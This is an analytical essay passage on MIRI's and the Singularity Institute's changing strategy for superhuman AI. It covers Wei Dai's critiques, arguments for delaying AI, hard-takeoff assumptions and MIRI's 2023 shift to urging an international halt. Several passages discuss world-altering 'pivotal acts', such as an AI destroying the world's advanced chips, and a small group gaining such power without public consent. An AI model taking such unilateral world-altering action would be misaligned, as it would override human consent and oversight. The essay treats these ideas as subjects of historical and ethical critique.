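Dai's version of enhancement takes time. A child born in 2010 would be 25 in 2035, so anyone in the 2000s who relied on such children also needed AI not to arrive before they grew up. Other people wanted delay for its own sake.

Eugene Leitl (2002), who was skeptical of Friendly AI, made an early case for delay in a mailing-list post of 7 March. He had nothing against AI as such and thought it inevitable in the long run. But he opposed building a self-improving AI during a "window of high vulnerability", while there were still many slow-thinking humans, all living on Earth and dependent on its ecosystem.

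Leitl's proposal was unusual because it would have changed the conditions that made failure unrecoverable. If some people lived elsewhere and could think as fast as an AI, a disaster on Earth might leave somebody to try again. Yudkowsky had reason to reject this. He expected a hostile superintelligence to reach those people too, and in 1999 he had told den Otter that the chance of escaping to Mars was effectively zero. The proposal would also have taken a very long time to carry out, and Leitl would have needed every AI project in the world to wait.

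Dai's first proposal to the Institute, in 2004, was much more modest. As he quotes it in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he suggested that the Institute might do more good by putting more resources into "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and exploring other approaches to the Singularity, such as studying human cognition and planning how to amplify intelligence once the technology existed. None of this required a ban, and a small charity could have started on it immediately.

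In 2001 the Institute argued against relinquishment because a failed ban would let careless developers take the lead. That argument doesn't apply to Dai's suggestion, because publishing a warning wouldn't make anyone fall behind. The better objection is that people might not listen. In his chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that AI researchers already thought it daring to discuss human-level AI, given how past discussions had gone. He wrote that they were tempted to congratulate themselves and stop there, and that talk of anything beyond human level would seem ridiculous. A charity that only warned such people might have achieved very little in 2004.

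The Institute warned other researchers, but it also said it meant to build a superhuman AI itself. Dai said in 2025 that he would be more tempted to excuse this plan if Yudkowsky or MIRI had stated at the time that no one should build AGI. He couldn't recall any such statement from before MIRI's recent change of strategy. Yudkowsky had told other researchers not to launch an AI without knowing it was safe, which is weaker advice than not building AGI at all, because each project can decide for itself that it knows its AI is safe.

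The value of delaying AI depends on the other risks humanity faces in the meantime. Suppose AI built now has an 80% chance of killing everyone, and twenty years of preparation would reduce that to 60%. If other dangers carry a 0.5% risk of extinction each year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving the wait, and the delay raises its overall chance of survival from 20% to about 36%. If other dangers carry a 50% risk of extinction over the twenty years, the overall chance is 20% with or without the delay. Yudkowsky initially feared a risk of roughly that size from nanotechnology. As that fear faded from his writing, he lost one of his better reasons for refusing to wait.

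### A theory for somebody else's AI

The Institute was already offering its theory to other projects, and Yudkowsky didn't insist that the Institute launch the first AI itself. On 8 June 2002 he wrote that the AI didn't have to be "*our*" seed AI. Leitl answered that if Yudkowsky made it, it was certainly his. Yudkowsky replied on 9 June that avoiding this was part of the problem, and that the result could be exactly the same as if any other sufficiently competent group had created the AI.

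If the result doesn't depend on which competent group builds the AI, the Institute could have specialized in theory and looked for another group to build it. One commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* suggested that if Yudkowsky finished a theory of Friendliness just as somebody else finished a powerful AGI, the two might be "combinable to some extent". Ben Goertzel, whose own team was writing code, thought a breakthrough could well come from practical work, and that people like Yudkowsky would then be extremely well positioned to guide the next steps.

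In the same discussion, Shane Legg wrote that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss some important things. In the 2011 call that GiveWell (2011) recorded, Jaan Tallinn conceded that neuroscientists and AGI startups could "absolutely" find something that made the Institute's work moot, but he considered the chance that they wouldn't important enough to justify the work. Dario Amodei thought the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that the most likely outcome was that they wouldn't apply at all.

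These objections are at least as serious for a team that plans to build its own AI from the theory. That team can choose a design to suit the theory, but if the concepts are wrong, it will still rely on them at launch. Mistakes by a group that only supplies theory can be less harmful, because the builder may notice that the advice doesn't fit.

Yudkowsky did not rely on another builder because he believed that nobody can add Friendliness to a finished design. The builder would need to involve the theorists from the start, and in the 2000s he saw no other project that took the problem seriously enough. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* identifies a further assumption, that a hard takeoff will almost certainly follow the first AGI and that only a mathematically designed AI can stay Friendly through it. On that assumption, the Institute had to pursue pure theory even if it was unlikely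 to finish first. The post argues that a working AGI would have to stray far from its mathematical origins, and that the proof of Friendliness might be wrong.

Predicting a hard takeoff supports the Institute's strategy much better than assuming one as a safety margin does. Someone who is almost sure of a hard takeoff has little reason to advise ordinary AGI developers, since they would expect those developers' systems to fail regardless. But someone who gives it a one in ten chance should want the developers to have whatever partial help is available, because it may be enough in the other nine cases.

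### Was it a bad plan even if Friendliness was easy?

In his 2025 post, Dai argued that the plan was bad even if nobody could have known how hard Friendliness would be. He expected its defenders to say that this uncertainty made the plan worth trying, in case Friendliness was easy. He was writing about the plan as it stood around 2013, but he had been arguing against its earlier versions since 2004.

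Dai first objected that the Institute would have relied on untested philosophy. An AI that acts for all of humanity needs some account of what makes an action right, and Yudkowsky had developed his own metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Dai thought Yudkowsky was too confident in it, and to a lesser extent in his theory of how an agent should make decisions. Dai considered it a bad idea to solve such problems under a deadline and then build the answers into an AI, especially if most professional philosophers still thought the answers were wrong.

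One participant questioned how much weight the philosophers' opinion deserved, since academic philosophy might be too broken to make progress and people who care about the truth sometimes have to reject widely held beliefs. But the same participant acknowledged that other people being wrong doesn't make you right. Someone could dismiss the entire profession and still have no good reason to launch an AI based on a private theory.

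Dai's second objection concerned what he called illegible safety problems, which a team may miss or be unable to explain to others. He thought no small team could find enough of them to justify launching its AI. So, in his view, the plan was pointless if the team was cautious, because it would never launch, and any team that did launch would be reckless. He had once raised a version of this objection with Yudkowsky, asking how the rest of a team could catch its only philosopher's mistakes. Dai would have worried less about a design that thousands of first-rate researchers had examined for years or decades, but the plan included no such review.

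The dilemma holds only if the standard for launching stays the same whatever the alternative is. A team that lacks the confidence to launch in ordinary circumstances can still be right to launch if a worse AI is about to appear, so Dai's point is strongest for a team that has time to wait. The participant who defended the plan at greatest length ended by saying that one remaining disagreement was how high the standard should be "in desperate straits".

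The other two objections would hold even if the AI worked perfectly. Success would have given a small group the power to alter or destroy the world at some point. Most people would not have trusted MIRI or any similar group with the plan had they known of it, so MIRI would have had to break ethical rules that most people accept. Dai compared this with the Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal that nobody should build superintelligence without "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that carries out humanity's wishes may partly answer the worry about power, but not the one about consent, because nobody had asked humanity whether it wanted such an AI.

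Byrnes agreed that the first four features Dai objected to were very bad, but he thought they belonged to the situation and would come with any plan. He thought superintelligence needed ideas more than computing power, and that somebody would build it eventually. He imagined an international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and expected it to follow a fairer procedure than MIRI building the AI in 2010 but to turn out no better, and probably much worse. He thought the project would still improvise its ethics, overlook hidden problems, put a few people within reach of enormous power and endanger everyone without their permission. If it waited for a global consensus, he expected somebody else to finish first. Dai's remaining objection, that the plan inspired rivals, received a separate reply.

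Byrnes had always understood the argument for the plan to be that it was very bad but every other plan was worse. Dai therefore couldn't refute it just by listing its faults; he had to offer an alternative. This is the right way to judge a strategy, and Dai accepted the point and offered his proposal to enhance people and delay AI. Byrnes agreed that if the alternative was for nobody to build superintelligence, the main question was whether that was feasible. As he understood Yudkowsky's present view, people could hope to gain at most an extra decade or two, about as long as a child takes to grow up, and would then still need another plan.

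Another participant defended a conditional version of the Institute's plan. A group could try to solve Friendliness without being overconfident, use the solution to end the danger if it found one, and build nothing if it didn't. MIRI's researchers had mostly turned to other things when the problem proved too hard.

This is the most defensible form of the plan, but it requires the group to know whether its theory is correct. Suppose a hundred such groups try. Ninety find that their theory doesn't work and stop. Five have a correct theory, and five have one that looks correct and isn't. Being willing to stop prevents ninety disasters, but a group that launches still has only an even chance of success. Dai thought humanity was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas had fallen "wide of the mark". If they had almost worked, he wrote, MIRI itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

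### Did MIRI really mean to build it?

Oliver Habryka, who had been in close contact with MIRI researchers for about a decade, didn't recognize the plan Dai was attacking. He remembered a strategy of making technical progress on alignment, creating a public research field that could help, and improving the judgement of the people who would make the important decisions. Dai's post originally described a plan for a Friendly AI "to take over the world", but Dai changed the wording to "world-altering" after talking to Habryka and to Jessica, another participant, who recalled strategy discussions at MIRI.

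Habryka saw a great difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever builds a very powerful AI on how to use it well. MIRI had published such advice. It used the term "pivotal act" for an action large enough to end the danger from other AIs, such as destroying the world's advanced computer chips. Jessica remembered suggesting that an AI could earn billions of dollars instead, and being told that this was far too small. She thought it unclear how much of this MIRI intended to do itself. Habryka couldn't rule out that MIRI had meant to build such a system, but he thought it fairly unlikely and objected to people treating the claim as common knowledge.

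Dai answered that he was mostly talking about a period more than twelve years earlier, and that people at MIRI had had different intentions, with Yudkowsky the keenest to be personally involved in building a world-altering AI. Much of the dispute arose because Dai and Habryka were talking about different periods. There is little doubt that the Institute meant to build the AI in the 2000s, because its tax filings gave that as its mission. Habryka's decade began around 2015, and the Institute's rules had changed by the time he arrived.

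MIRI rewrote its bylaws in early 2013. Under the new bylaws, its purpose is to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. It is to do research, raise awareness, advise others and, "as necessary", implement such an intelligence with humane and stable goals. Muehlhauser described the wording as a compromise between himself and Yudkowsky. He hoped MIRI would never need to build a Friendly AI, but felt he had to stay open to the possibility that building one would be wisest. He also wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI "in particular", or a functional equivalent, creating the Friendly AI.

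Nobody at MIRI had come to believe a failed launch could be corrected. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky held the same premise and disagreed about who should act on it. But the bylaws didn't commit MIRI to either alternative Dai had proposed in 2004. In the same year, MIRI decided to put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

Around 2015 or 2016, the plan for AI also became less ambitious. One participant recalled a deliberate switch from an AI that would permanently carry out humanity's wishes to a limited one that would do science and engineering and make the world stable. A team of people, probably uploaded into computers, could then solve the whole problem of Friendliness without time pressure. Human enhancement was therefore part of the plan again, now made possible by an AI.

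### From building to stopping

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, as it explained in its January 2024 strategy update. Its main aim became to increase the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood the problem far better and could secure such systems. It also planned to explain its view of the danger to a wide audience. It continued some technical research, but expected to give it a lower priority, and had become more pessimistic that this work would succeed in time unless government action allowed more time for it.

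MIRI still held this position in 2026, when it called on its website for AI development to stop until someone had solved alignment. Habryka described the proposed international ban as MIRI's current idea of a pivotal act, perhaps followed by a program of intelligence augmentation. MIRI had once hoped to build the first superhuman AI itself, and its new recommendation was close to what Dai had suggested to it almost twenty years before it changed course.

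| Belief | The Institute in the 2000s | MIRI since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Second attempts | None after a failed launch | None, because extinction would leave nobody to try again |
| Difficulty of alignment | A small extra task in 2001, a hard one by 2008, but within reach of a small team | So hard that its main line of research from 2017 largely failed |
| Time left | Perhaps enough for a careful project to finish first | Probably too little unless governments stop the race |
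| Government action | A ban would fail and help the careless | An international halt is worth putting first |

MIRI need not have become much more hopeful about governments to make the change in the last row, which seems the greatest. Suppose it had always given a halt a 5% chance of saving humanity, and had given its own research 30% in 2005 and 1% in 2023. The halt would have become the better choice by 2023 even if MIRI's opinion of politicians had stayed the same. The evidence fits this explanation fairly well. In 2020, over two years before it turned to policy, MIRI reported that its research had failed, and it still describes extinction as the default outcome.

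In 2001, Yudkowsky reasoned that a definite 20% risk was better than a gamble on complete safety. That comparison also changes once a 20% risk is no longer achievable. If building an AI now carries a 95% risk whether or not people have first tried to ban it, trying a ban with a 5% chance of working lowers the total risk to about 90%. A failed ban could once have meant losing a good chance of building a Friendly AI, but someone who no longer thinks the chance is good has little to lose by trying.

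The no-retries premise stayed the same throughout. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky still wrote that people had to align a dangerous AI on the "first critical try". He had used the same belief in 2001 to argue for building an AI and in 2008 to argue against launching one yet, and MIRI now relies on it to argue for an international halt.

Habryka credited Dai with being right early. He said that human enhancement and similar strategies now seemed much better to him than building an AI. He also said he hadn't fully realized how real the debate had been at the time. He didn't judge Yudkowsky too harshly, because Yudkowsky had always given substantial probability to Dai's view.

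But MIRI and Dai reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Dai thought MIRI had abandoned its plan mainly because of new evidence about how hard alignment was. A convincing solution from a small team would largely remove that reason for a halt, and MIRI wants the halt to last only until the problem is solved. Dai would still want to know who had checked the philosophy, who would hold the power, and whether anyone had asked the public.
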